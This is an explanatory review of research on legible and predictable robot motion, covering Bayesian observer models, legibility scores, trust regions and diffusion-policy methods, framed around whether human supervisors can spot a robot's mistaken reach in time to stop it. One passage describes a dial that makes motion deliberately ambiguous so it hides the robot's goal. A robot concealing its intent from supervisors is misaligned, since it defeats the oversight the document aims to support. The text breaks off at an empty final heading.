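# Legible and Predictable Robot Motion and Human Oversight

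## What a person needs in order to oversee a moving robot

The legibility and predictability of a robot's motion both depend on the person watching. Motion is legible if someone who does not know the robot's goal can work it out early, and predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. The terms are used in human-robot interaction, the branch of robotics concerned with machines that work near people. Researchers in that field mostly want smoother teamwork, such as a person and a robot clearing a table together without reaching for the same plate. The same properties matter for oversight, because a person watching a robot to stop its mistakes has to work out what it is doing before it has finished.

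Suppose someone asks a robot arm at a kitchen counter for a mug that stands ten centimetres from a medicine bottle, which the arm should leave alone. If the arm reaches for the mug in a straight line, then halfway there its gripper is only five centimetres from where it would be if it were heading for the bottle. That is less than the width of a hand, so up to that point the right reach and the wrong one look much the same to the person watching.

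### Five steps from movement to correction

The person in the kitchen is a supervisor, someone who watches the robot and can stop or correct it. Keeping the arm off the medicine takes five steps, each of which depends on the one before. The supervisor has to see the movement, infer the robot's goal, judge whether that goal is acceptable, and intervene, and then the robot has to comply.

A supervisor often can't easily see the robot's motion. They may be at the sink with their back turned, or the robot's forearm may hide its gripper. Even an attentive person watches from one place. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods for making motion expressive assumed an all-seeing observer, whereas a real person's viewpoint biases how they perceive the motion. For someone in the kitchen who sees the mug and the bottle lined up one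 behind the other, the ten-centimetre gap between them appears only as a difference in depth, which is hard to judge.

Even with a perfect view, a supervisor may not be able to tell which object the arm is reaching for. They must then either stop every doubtful reach, which makes the robot useless, or wait until the gripper closes, when it is too late to prevent a wrong grasp.

To judge whether a robot should continue, a person needs knowledge that its movement cannot supply. A visitor might correctly see that the arm is heading for the bottle but not know that it holds medicine, or might assume that the robot is moving it aside to reach the mug. In either case, the visitor could identify the target correctly and still let the robot pick up the medicine.

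A person can intervene by stopping the robot, physically correcting it, such as by pushing its arm away, or taking over the controls. Each of these requires a way to do it and enough time to act. A relative who watches on a video feed with no stop button can only watch, however well they understand what is happening.

Oversight also depends on the robot complying with corrections. An arm that halts when someone shouts, then resumes the same reach a second later, has stopped without correcting its motion. Stopping can also be dangerous. A safety engineer quoted in a report carried by Mint said that a two-legged humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

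Legible motion directly affects only one of these steps, the inference. It does not help a person who is looking elsewhere, and it cannot make a robot obey. If it works, the supervisor understands sooner where the arm is going, which leaves more time before the reach ends for judging, intervening and stopping.

### Goals, objectives and handwriting

A goal here means the end state of the robot's current movement, such as the gripper closed around the mug. The robot's objective is broader, and is whatever the designers or the training process optimise its overall behaviour for. Engineers may write the objective down as a reward or cost function, or it may be only implicit in a learned policy, a trained model that turns what the robot senses into movements. The same goal can serve many objectives. An arm might pick up a medicine bottle because it mistook the bottle for a mug, or because its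 training rewarded clear counters, and the reach could look identical in both cases.

Most robots move functionally, meaning their planners search only for a way to reach the goal without hitting anything. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) observe in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* that this suits a robot working alone, but that people working beside a robot interpret what it does. They define legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, and predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

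Dragan and Srinivasa use handwriting to explain the difference between predictable and legible motion, which are easily confused. People write a diary by habit and with little effort, and the result is predictable, since a friend who opened it would expect the usual scrawl and be surprised by careful lettering. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014), a plain-language account of the same work, adds that the same friend might be annoyed to get a letter in that scrawl. Writing legibly for others takes conscious effort, and the result looks different from what the writer would produce alone.

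Dragan and Srinivasa base the comparison on a distinction from the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, between inferring a goal from an action and inferring an action from a goal. Someone who sees a person pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that they want coffee, and legibility serves this first kind of inference. Someone who already knows that the person wants coffee expects them to pour beans into the grinder, which is the kind of inference that predictability serves.

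When there is only one object to reach for, a direct reach is both predictable and legible, since people expect it and can tell from it where the arm is going. When a second object is nearby, the most predictable motion may no longer be the most legible. Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate this with a robot hand reaching for a green object beside a red one. A straight reach is what the observer expects, but it leaves them unsure for a while which object the hand will grasp. They can tell sooner if the hand curves away from the red object, even though they would not have predicted that route. In the kitchen, the legible reach for the mug would swing out on the side away from the medicine.

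The supervisor asked for the mug, so they believe they already know the goal and expect to see a reach for the mug. The first half of a straight reach for the bottle looks almost the same, so a robot that moves predictably can get far into a mistaken reach before anything looks wrong. A robot that bent its path to show which object it was reaching for would reveal the error earlier. This holds even if the robot had confused the mug with the bottle, because it would then swing away from the real mug and towards the far side of the bottle.

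### The precondition argument

The case for caring about legibility as a matter of oversight, rather than of comfort or teamwork, is a short argument:

1. A person can stop a wrong action before it does harm only if they recognise it in time.
2. The robot's motion is often the only signal they have to recognise it by.
3. So the motion must make the robot's goal apparent early.

To stop a robot deliberately before it makes a mistake, a supervisor must, almost by definition, first recognize that the mistake is coming. A supervisor may hit the button by luck, and a software limit can keep the gripper away from all bottles without any supervisor, but in neither case does a person catch a mistake. How early the supervisor must recognize the mistake depends on how long people take to react and how long the machine takes to halt, and both have to be measured.

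Whether a robot signals only through its motion varies by product. NEO, a home humanoid from the American company 1X, has rings of light where its ears would be. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, they change colour while a remote employee is driving the robot. This is useful for showing who is in control, but it doesn't show which object the hand is heading for. A robot could also say its goal aloud or show it on a screen. But if it mistook a medicine bottle for the mug, it would say "mug" while reaching for the medicine. The arm's path would at least point at the bottle.

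The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that people recognise a wrong action by its goal. They often do, but an arm with the right goal can still do damage. It might sweep a bottle off the counter while reaching for a mug, and making that goal clear would not warn anyone about the bottle. The share of household harm that comes from wrong goals rather than clumsiness limits how much legible motion could prevent, and this share also needs to be measured.

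Even if every premise is true, the argument establishes only a necessary condition for oversight. Motion that reveals the robot's goal early gives the supervisor a chance to intervene, but only experiments can show whether people take that chance, and whether they do so more often than with ordinary motion.

### From museum guides to a formal definition

The first robots to spend weeks among the public took almost no account of how people would interpret their movements. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) traces the field to two museum guides, RHINO in Bonn in 1997 and MINERVA in Washington in 1998. Both served thousands of tour requests, and both treated visitors as moving obstacles. This was enough to avoid collisions, but it led to awkward behaviour. Robots built this way tend to get in people's way and to fall into what researchers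 call the reciprocal dance. The robot fails to anticipate a person and makes a move that surprises them, the surprise makes the person's reaction harder for the robot to predict, and the two dodge from side to side.

Human-aware planning developed in response during the 2000s. Its planners kept the robot out of a person's personal space, for instance, or kept its movements within the person's field of view. Dragan and Srinivasa sort the earlier attempts at legible motion into three groups. Some researchers tried to make robots move as people expect, for example by learning from human demonstrations, and hoped this would also make the motion clear. Others made the robot easier to see. A third group, around 2011, applied principles from animation such as anticipation, in which a cartoon character makes a preparatory movement that shows what it is about to do.

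None of this work had a settled definition of legibility. Researchers used the word for motion whose intention an observer could recognise, infer or understand, and one 2013 definition also included matching the observer's expectations. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gave legibility and predictability separate mathematical definitions, based on the idea that observers expect a robot to move efficiently towards its goal. Its experiments confirmed that the two can conflict. The 2014 paper added a way to generate legible motion as well as score it. Robohub notes that exaggeration, a principle of Disney animation, emerged from the mathematics although nobody had built it in.

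### Humanoids in 2026

For years, supervised kitchen robots were mostly confined to laboratories. They are now becoming consumer products, though more slowly than the shipment figures suggest. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put humanoid shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of the year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gave a rival estimate of about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Forecasts for the whole of 2026 range from Counterpoint's figure of just over 50,000 to the roughly 82,000 cited by Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) in *What “Safe Robot” Means*. The spread suggests that people count these machines loosely, but the number is growing several-fold in a year by any of these counts.

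Few of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count do housework. More than 60% went to entertainment, data collection or research, and nearly all the rest went to service and guidance roles, manufacturing and logistics.

Trials and orders show the move towards homes better. In September, Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* described how the Californian company Figure sent its humanoid into 30 homes new to it to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robot finished the whole task 56% of the time, against 9% for a comparable model without the same pretraining on human behaviour. 1X is taking orders for NEO at $20,000, with American deliveries planned to start in 2026 and remote human help for harder chores, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The Chinese firm PrimeBOT sells cheaper personal robots, starting at 19,999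 yuan (about $3,000), and had built 10,000 of them by early November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*.

San Francisco already has humanoid cleaners for hire. Tau Robotics opened a pilot to 1,000 households in the summer, with robots that cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). By November it had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. People control the robots remotely for now. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) relays one reporter's account that the robot struggled with the front stairs and kept stalling on the first visit, and left taps dripping and knocked things over on the second.

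Remote piloting matters for oversight because a pilot who steers the arm already knows its goal. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that robots that once needed remote control or painstaking programming can now take a goal and act on their own. A robot told to "tidy the kitchen" has to pick dozens of smaller goals that nobody has spelled out, and the supervisor has to infer each of these by watching the robot. Supervisors have some time to do this for now, because robots are two to ten times slower than people at household tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026), but that margin will shrink as the machines improve.

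Better reliability will not soon remove the need to watch the robot either. Rachman and colleagues write that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour to use it. They calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements. Someone guarding the medicine bottle would have to spot one bad movement among ninety-nine good ones, and if they stopped the arm at every doubtful reach, they could not expect to get the mug.

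## How observers infer a goal from movement, and how planners use this

To make a robot's goal clear, a planner has to predict which goal an observer will infer from part of a movement. The standard calculation uses a finding from psychology that people assume others act efficiently. Gergely and Csibra call this the principle of rational action, and it seems to apply to machines too. Dragan and Srinivasa cite an experiment in which six-and-a-half-month-old infants attributed goals to the movements of both a humanoid robot and a person.

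Someone who assumes the arm moves efficiently but doesn't know its goal can ask which object its path so far would be an efficient way to approach. The observer model is a way to calculate the answer.

### From efficient paths to probable goals

The model begins with a cost function, C, which measures, for every path, whatever the observer expects the robot to keep small, such as the distance its hand travels. The observer most expects the path with the lowest cost.

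Nobody is astonished when an arm strays a centimetre from the ideal line, though. The model therefore leaves every path some probability, and makes costlier paths exponentially less probable:

P(path) ∝ exp(−C[path])

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. Dragan and Srinivasa justify the exponential by maximum entropy, the principle of choosing the distribution with the fewest assumptions beyond a given average cost.

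An observer inferring a robot's goal has seen only the beginning of its path. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the probability of a goal given that beginning is proportional to the goal's probability before the robot moved, multiplied by the probability that a robot with that goal would begin this way. The second probability is the share of all paths from the start to that goal, weighted by their probability, that begin this way.

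There are infinitely many ways to finish a path, so Dragan and Srinivasa use a shortcut. They replace the sum over all the possible endings with a constant times the term for the cheapest ending. This works well when costs rise in the same way around every cheapest path, and is a rougher guide otherwise. The result is the formula at the centre of the field:

P(G | path so far) ∝ [exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

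- G is one of the candidate goals, meaning the goals the observer considers possible in the scene.
- S is the point where the hand started, and Q is where it is now.
- C[path so far] is the cost of the movement from S to Q.
- V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest way to reach G from Q, and V_G(S) is the cost of the cheapest way to reach it from the start.
- P(G) is the prior, or how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved.

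Calculating the right-hand side for each candidate goal and dividing each value by the total gives probabilities that add up to one.

The fraction compares reaching G by way of the observed movement with reaching G in the best possible way. If the movement so far is a sensible start for fetching the mug but a wasteful one for fetching the bottle, the mug becomes more likely to be the goal and the bottle less likely.

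The cost of the path so far is the same for every candidate goal, so it cancels out of the formula. The probabilities therefore depend only on the hand's present position, and are the same whether it wandered there or went directly. The probabilities of the candidate goals must also add up to one, so the model cannot represent an observer who decides that the robot is doing something else or has broken down. Planners compensate with a trust region, an upper limit on the path's cost.

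### The mug and the bottle in numbers

Suppose the gripper starts at (0, 0), the medicine bottle stands at (−5, 50) and the mug at (5, 50), all in centimetres. Each centimetre of path adds 0.5 to the cost, and the observer initially thinks both goals are equally likely. These values are assumed for illustration.

Halfway along a straight reach for the mug, the gripper is at (2.5, 25), which is 25.1 cm from the mug and 26.1 cm from the bottle. The starting point is equally far from both objects, so V_G(S) cancels as well, and the odds depend only on the difference between the two remaining distances, about 0.98 cm. The odds in favour of the mug are exp(0.5 × 0.98), or about 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 62%.

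If the path instead bends to the right and passes through (10, 25), the mug is 25.5 cm from there and the bottle 29.2 cm, and the probability of the mug rises to 86%. On the straight reach, the probability would not get to 86% until the gripper had covered about four fifths of the distance.

These figures depend heavily on the weight of 0.5, which expresses how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. With a weight of 0.1, they would be 52% and 59%, so the observer would learn little even from the bent path. With a weight of 2, the straight path alone would give 88% at the halfway point. The bent path is clearer in every case, but determining how much clearer requires data from real observers.

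The prior matters too, especially for oversight. Suppose a supervisor has asked for a mug and starts out 90% sure that the robot will reach for it, but the robot reaches for the medicine bottle by mistake. Halfway along a straight reach, the supervisor would give the bottle a probability of only 15%. If the arm bent away to the left instead, as it would in a legible reach for the bottle, that probability would rise to 41%, but the supervisor would still think the robot was probably reaching for the mug. On this model, the more someone trusts a robot to do as they ask, the more evidence they need to recognize that it is doing something else.

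### Two scores that pull apart

Dragan and Srinivasa use the same cost function to score a path in two ways. The predictability score depends only on the cost of the whole path:

Predictability = exp(−C[path])

The legibility score is the average probability that an observer gives the true goal, G*, over the course of the movement, with more weight on the early moments:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

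Here t is time and f(t) is the weighting. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero by the end.

In the kitchen, the straight path is 50.2 cm long and the bent path, made of two straight pieces, is 52.4 cm. The extra length makes the bent path only 0.34 times as predictable as the straight one. But if the hand moves at a steady speed, the bent path has a higher legibility score, 0.71 against 0.59.

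The scores diverge because the objects are close together, so the first half of the best route to the mug is also nearly the best way to start toward the bottle. To show that it is reaching for the mug, the arm has to take a path that would be inefficient for reaching the bottle, which also takes it off the best route to the mug. If the mug and bottle stood 40 cm apart, an observer would assign the mug a probability of more than 99% halfway along a straight reach, and bending the path would make the goal almost no clearer.

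Researchers still use both definitions in much the same form. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) restates them but replaces the particular cost function with a general model of human expectations. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use the legibility score as one of seven features to predict when a person will step in to correct a robot. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legibility to the individual actions of a robot that a person is helping to steer.

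### How exaggeration emerges

An engineer can use a legibility score to judge which of two paths is clearer, but needs another method to generate a clear path. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa used gradient ascent, which improves a path through many small changes, each in the direction that raises the score fastest.

The planner stores a path as a list of points. It starts from the most predictable path, which in the kitchen is the straight line. For each point, it then calculates how the legibility score would change if the point moved slightly, and it shifts the whole path a little in the direction that raises the score:

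new path = old path + (1/η) M⁻¹ × (gradient of the legibility score)

The number η sets the step size. The matrix M spreads each push along the neighbouring points, so the path bulges smoothly instead of forming a spike. The planner repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

In the kitchen, moving the midpoint of the straight path one centimetre to the right raises the probability that the mug is the goal, judged at that point, from 62% to 66%. The path becomes less than half a millimetre longer, because small departures from a straight line add very little length. The planner therefore starts bending the path away from the bottle at once, and keeps bending it. The exaggeration arises because moving in that direction makes the bottle a less probable goal, although nobody built it into the planner.

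*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) suggests a psychological explanation for why this should work on people. A legible movement must first surprise observers enough that they look for a reason, and the true goal must then supply it. For example, an arm that swings out to the right looks odd until the observer notices the mug it is reaching for.

Dragan and Srinivasa found that the path bends more when the candidate goals are closer together or the reach is shorter. Shifting the weighting f(t) moves the bend earlier or later. If the target stands between two other objects, the straight path is the most legible, because bending to either side would suggest a neighbouring object.

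With the cost that Dragan and Srinivasa used, the sum of squared speeds, the gradient never reaches zero at any finite distance, so without a limit the planner would push the path outwards forever. The planner can also settle on a path that is better only than similar paths, so the result can depend on the starting path. It also needs V_G, the minimum cost of reaching the goal, for every candidate goal at every point along the path. Squared speeds give a simple formula for V_G, which lets the planner run in real time even for an arm with many joints. When the arm also has to avoid obstacles, there is usually no such formula, and engineers have to approximate V_G.

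### Testing the model on people

All of this depends on a guess about how people think, which Dragan and Srinivasa tested online with 432 participants. The participants watched videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a simulated dot, a person whose head was cropped out so that the eyes wouldn't reveal the goal, or HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. Each character made one reach that scored higher for predictability and one that scored higher for legibility. HERB's more predictable reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while its more legible reach scored 0.42 and 0.67, so even the calculated difference in legibility was slight.

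To measure predictability, the researchers told participants the goal and asked them to draw the path they expected. The participants then watched both reaches and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched. They rated the predictable reach 0.8 points higher on average. To measure legibility, other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They got no points for a wrong answer and more points for an earlier right one. The legible reach averaged 6.75 points and the predictable one 5.73. Guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5.

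Both differences were statistically significant but small. Each had an effect size of 0.02, meaning the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation between responses, even though participants were watching slowed-down videos with nothing else to do. The conflict between legibility and predictability is real, but the study doesn't show that bending a path makes a large difference to the average observer.

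The results also varied by character. The predictability result was clear for the dot. For the human character, the paper counts the result as support but reports a p-value of 0.28, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, which may be a typo for 0.028. The prediction failed for HERB, as participants expected the bent reach at least as much as the straight one. When they drew the path they expected, some drew straight lines and others drew something like the bent path.

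To find out why, the researchers asked five people without technical training how they thought HERB would reach for the object. They got five different answers:

- One expected the hand to come in from the right because it was too big and would otherwise knock over the other object.
- Another also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a person.
- A third thought that HERB would move one joint at a time, in two straight segments.
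- A fourth imagined a grasp from above.
- The fifth thought that HERB would push against the other object to get a grip.

Five people are too few to show how common any of these expectations is. But their answers suggest that observers of an unfamiliar robot don't share a single cost function, and the model depends on a shared one. HERB's legible reach still helped people identify the goal. Perhaps an observer can treat an arm's lean to the right as a clue to the goal without having a firm expectation of the arm's path.

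Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the cost function from movements that the observer demonstrates, or letting people get used to the robot until their expectations match how it moves. In their early tests, familiarity helped when the motion looked natural, but its benefit was severely limited when the motion was less natural. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* also recommends using demonstrations and feedback to learn what people expect.

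### Doing without the integral

A simpler way to make motion legible is to work out how the robot would move towards each of the other goals, and then avoid moving like that. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) builds this into a planner for wheeled service robots, such as one that carries food to a restaurant table. The planner, which needs no training, first computes a short path towards each person the robot might be serving. It then chooses the robot's actual path using a score that penalizes heading in the same direction as the paths to the wrong people and favours resembling the path to the right one. It recalculates as the robot moves, and it ignores stretches that the intended observer can't see.

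This method was tested with people, unlike most of the later work. In an online study, 132 participants watched clips of a simulated restaurant from a customer's position and said whom the robot was approaching. Each planner's score was the average share of correct answers over three successive quarters of the journey, with more weight on the earlier ones. The legible planner scored between 0.75 and 0.85, and an ordinary planner between 0.5 and 0.6. The advantage was clear in the first two quarters and gone by the third, when the ordinary robot's destination had become obvious too. This pattern is desirable for oversight because early information is the most useful.

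Amirian and colleagues had hoped for scores above 0.8 throughout, and they warn that the extra cost term can make the robot zigzag. They also ran the planner on a real Pepper robot to show that it worked rather than to test observers.

### Learning what the observer expects

Amirian and colleagues could write a cost function for ordinary driving, but many newer robots run on learned policies, which may have no explicit cost function to put into the observer formula.

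One response is to learn the observer model separately. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) replaced the hand-written cost with a neural network that estimates how strongly passing through a given point on a path suggests a given goal. Adding up the estimates along the path gives each candidate goal a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The network stays fixed after training, and a planner could use it to rate or improve any path, including paths through new arrangements of objects.

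Wallkötter and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 simulated reaches across 250 table layouts. When they tested it on objects in new positions, it matched Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score about 90% of the time. But the training labels came from that score and three other hand-written formulas, so the network learned to imitate researchers' theories about observers. Like the original formula, it would not account for someone who expected HERB to grasp from above. The network could be trained on people's real guesses instead, but it needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues concede is too many for people to label by hand.

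### Steering a diffusion policy

Researchers have also tried to make the learned policy itself produce legible motion. Most of this work uses diffusion policies, which are closely related to AI image generators. During training, engineers add random noise to recorded movements, and the network learns to predict that noise. To produce a new movement, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step until a plausible sequence of actions remains.

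Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser*, published in 2024, trained such a policy on movements that people had demonstrated by remote control. The recordings needed no labels for legibility. The policy received the goal of each demonstration as an input, and sometimes a blank instead, so that it learned to predict noise with or without a goal. All the steering happens at run time, when the method combines three of the policy's predictions:

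noise = (1 + w) × noise(true goal) − αw × noise(other goal) − (1 − α)w × noise(no goal)

The weight w sets the strength of the steering, and α sets the fraction of it that goes towards avoiding the other goal. The best values of α were close to 1. This steering favours actions that were common when demonstrators wanted the true goal and rare when they wanted the other one.

This is close to what the Bayesian observer does, except that the demonstrators' habits replace the cost function. Bronars and colleagues make a similar comparison, though they note that their method uses only the latest stretch of movement, while the original score uses the whole path so far. The substitution removes the need for a hand-written cost function, but it implicitly assumes that an observer expects what the demonstrators happened to do.

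The researchers tested the method by having a robot arm reach for one of two blocks. An automatic score measured how far the arm stayed from the wrong block, with more weight on early moments. They scaled it so that the least legible demonstration scored 0 and the most legible scored 1. An ordinary diffusion policy averaged 0.77 in simulation and 0.42 on a real arm. Steering raised these averages to 1.14 and 0.68, and the arm succeeded just as often.

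However, if the steering stayed strong throughout the movement, it pushed the arm into positions that no demonstration had covered, and the arm often couldn't recover. Bronars and colleagues therefore gradually reduced the steering weight as the arm moved, which also suits legibility because the early part of the movement matters most.

The method also can't produce clear behaviour that the demonstrators never showed. In longer simulated kitchen tasks, a robot could show its goal most clearly by going first to the one object that distinguished that goal from the alternative. In the hardest version of the task, doing so would have scored 0.73. The steered policy scored 0.26, barely above the ordinary policy's 0.22, because the demonstrators had always handled the objects in a fixed order.

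Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, made the legibility of a robot's motion adjustable. They generated a wide variety of curved paths and scored them with a simplified observer model, in which a goal becomes more probable as the hand gets closer to it than to the alternatives. They then ranked the paths from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). One diffusion model learned to generate a path for any given point on this scale, and a second learned to turn the path into robot actions. At run time, an operator or another program only has to choose a number on the scale.

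In simulated reaches with the dial at 1, the arm always reached its target and kept away from the wrong block about as well as it did under Legibility Diffuser. Turning the dial down made the motion steadily more ambiguous, which Shi and colleagues suggest could be useful against an adversary. A supervisor has reason to care who controls the dial, since a robot at −1 moves in a way that hides where it is going.

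### Bending only when the scene calls for it

A robot that exaggerates every reach wastes effort whenever its goal is already obvious. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) made the style of movement depend on the layout of the scene. They trained an ordinary diffusion policy on 200 simulated demonstrations and froze it. They then trained a network on top of it to encode where the objects are, along with two small modules, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth.

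At run time, the program draws an ellipse around the stretch between the robot and its target. If another candidate goal falls inside the ellipse, the program counts the scene as ambiguous and switches on the legibility module. Otherwise it switches on the efficiency module. In the block-reaching test, the researchers measured how well the arm kept away from the wrong block and how short its path was, scaling both by the range found in the demonstrations:

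| Policy | Ambiguous scene: distance from wrong block | Ambiguous scene: efficiency | Clear scene: distance from wrong block | Clear scene: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Scene-dependent policy | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the scene-dependent policy kept less distance than Legibility Diffuser but took a much shorter path. In clear scenes it was the most efficient of the three. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues had to rebuild Legibility Diffuser themselves and choose its settings, so it may be able to perform better than it did in this comparison. On a real robot arm, the scene-dependent policy took about five seconds to compute a movement, roughly as long as the ordinary policy.

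None of the three diffusion methods has yet been tested with human observers. Their scores increase with distance from the wrong object. This is a reasonable proxy for clarity in a simple reach between two blocks, but the scores would keep rising long after a person had become confused. All three groups list such tests as future work.

The methods also depend on the robot's own list of candidate goals. On the real arm, the ellipse test considered only the blocks that a camera system had detected. In the kitchen, a robot might mistake the medicine bottle for the mug and fail to detect the real mug. It would then find nothing inside the ellipse, treat the scene as clear, and reach for the medicine in a straight line.

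## What legibility costs in efficiency

When a robot bends its reach to reveal its goal, the path gets longer. The movement may also take more time, look less like what people expect, and bring the arm closer to nearby objects. These effects don't increase together, so a planner can limit one while another grows.

### Distance, time, expectation and clearance

In the kitchen example, the bent reach for the mug is about 4% longer than the straight one. At the same speed, the arm would need about 4% more time, or 0.4 seconds on a ten-second reach. It could avoid the delay by moving slightly faster.

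When people try to make their movements clear to others, they seem to lose efficiency mostly by taking longer. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (*Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, 2018) filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles. In one condition the experimenter ignored them, and in the other the experimenter watched while they tried to show which bottle they were after. The average reach took 650 milliseconds in the first condition and 750 in the second. Participants often changed their grasp too, for example by taking a bottle from above, but only a few bent their paths noticeably, and only in awkward layouts.

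Observers are less likely to expect the bent path, which the predictability score rates about a third as predictable as the straight one. That score is based on what people expect the robot to minimize, which may differ from what is efficient for the robot. For example, the path that changes an arm's joint angles least can make the hand sweep strangely. A robot that moves its hand in a straight line may therefore already be giving up some efficiency to move as people expect.

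Reduced clearance from obstacles is the easiest drawback to overlook. Dragan and Srinivasa ran their legibility planner in a scene with an obstacle, using a cost function that penalised coming too close to it. The planner still moved the path much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because going that way separated the two goals. If a wine glass stood to the right of the mug, the same planner would bend the arm's path towards the glass to keep it away from the medicine. The supervisor would learn sooner that the arm was heading for the mug, but the arm would be more likely to hit the glass.

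### Why a planner needs a limit

Small bends add little to the length of the path, but large ones add much more. The table shows what happens in the kitchen as the halfway point of the reach moves further to the right. It uses the same assumed cost of 0.5 per centimetre as before, and each bent path consists of two straight pieces.

| Sideways position at halfway point | Path length | Extra length | Probability of the mug at that point |
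|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm (straight reach) | 50.2 cm | none | 62% |
| 10 cm | 52.4 cm | 4% | 86% |
| 20 cm | 61.2 cm | 22% | 96% |
| 40 cm | 90.2 cm | 79% | 99% |

The first bend adds about 2 cm of path and raises the probability by 24 percentage points. Widening the bend from 20 cm to 40 cm adds 29 cm of path and raises it by only 3 points. At 40 cm, the path is about two billionths as predictable as the straight one, but the observer formula leaves out the cost of the path so far. So without a limit, the planner would keep bending the path long after a person had decided that the arm was reaching for something else or had broken down.

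Dragan and Srinivasa's solution is to search for the most legible path only among those that satisfy

C[path] ≤ β

where β is the highest cost allowed. They call this set of paths a trust region, because the observer model deserves trust only inside it. In the kitchen, the straight path costs 25.1, the path through 10 cm costs 26.2 and the path through 20 cm costs 30.6. Setting β at 26.5 would allow the first bend and rule out the second. Setting it at 25 would leave the planner with no path at all.

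The limit has no effect on the planner until the path's cost C reaches β. From then on, the planner removes the part of each new step that would raise the cost further, and corrects the path if its cost has drifted above β. It can still make the path more legible by redistributing the bend, for example moving it earlier. This has the same effect as maximising legibility minus λC, where λ is a weight that the planner adjusts to keep the cost within the limit.

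The limit applies only to the total value of C. If C combines path length with closeness to obstacles, a planner could stay within the limit and still pass close to the wine glass. An engineer who wants to protect the glass would need to set a separate minimum distance.

### Finding the limit with human observers

The formula gives no value for β, so Dragan and Srinivasa ran an experiment to find one. They made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. One showed the most predictable path, and the others showed the most legible paths for β values of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each participant saw one video, slowed to 28 seconds, and stopped it when they recognised the goal. Earlier correct answers again scored higher. Of the 320 people recruited, 297 gave usable responses.

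As the trust region's size, β, increased, legibility rose at first, and the average score peaked at a β of 40. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one. The size of the trust region accounted for about 20% of the variation between responses, ten times the share in the earlier comparison of two reaches. This is therefore better evidence that bending a path can affect legibility considerably, at least when the path is shown as a dot moving on a screen.

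Dragan and Srinivasa expected scores to fall again at high values of β, but they only levelled off. The distribution of responses suggested that this was because the score missed any confusion partway through the motion. With the widest path, people tended to answer either almost immediately or at the end, when the dot's arrival revealed the answer.

In a follow-up, 90 people watched the whole first half of a path, named the goal, and rated their confidence and how far they believed the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence, counted against people who guessed wrong, was higher at β = 40 than on either the predictable path or the β = 320 path. The paper's p-value for this comparison, 0.45, doesn't fit its test statistic and looks like a misprint. A much clearer result was that people who saw the β = 320 path believed far more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. A supervisor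 who thought this about a robot arm might well stop it when it was reaching for the right object.

The value of 40 applies only to that dot, that scene and that cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning β from the user or setting it by how ambiguous the scene is. They also think β should be smaller for human movement, because people in their earlier study seemed to lose confidence when a human reached even slightly oddly. Humanoid robots may need a smaller β than industrial-looking arms for the same reason, though this experiment did not test a humanoid robot.

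The same levelling-off appears in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, where 20 people steered a dot with a robot's help. Halfway through each trial, they said which of two goals they thought the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary help, 96% with a medium weight on legibility and 99% with a high weight. The difference between the medium and high weights was not significant, and some participants found the high weight too assertive.

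### Whether the team gets the time back

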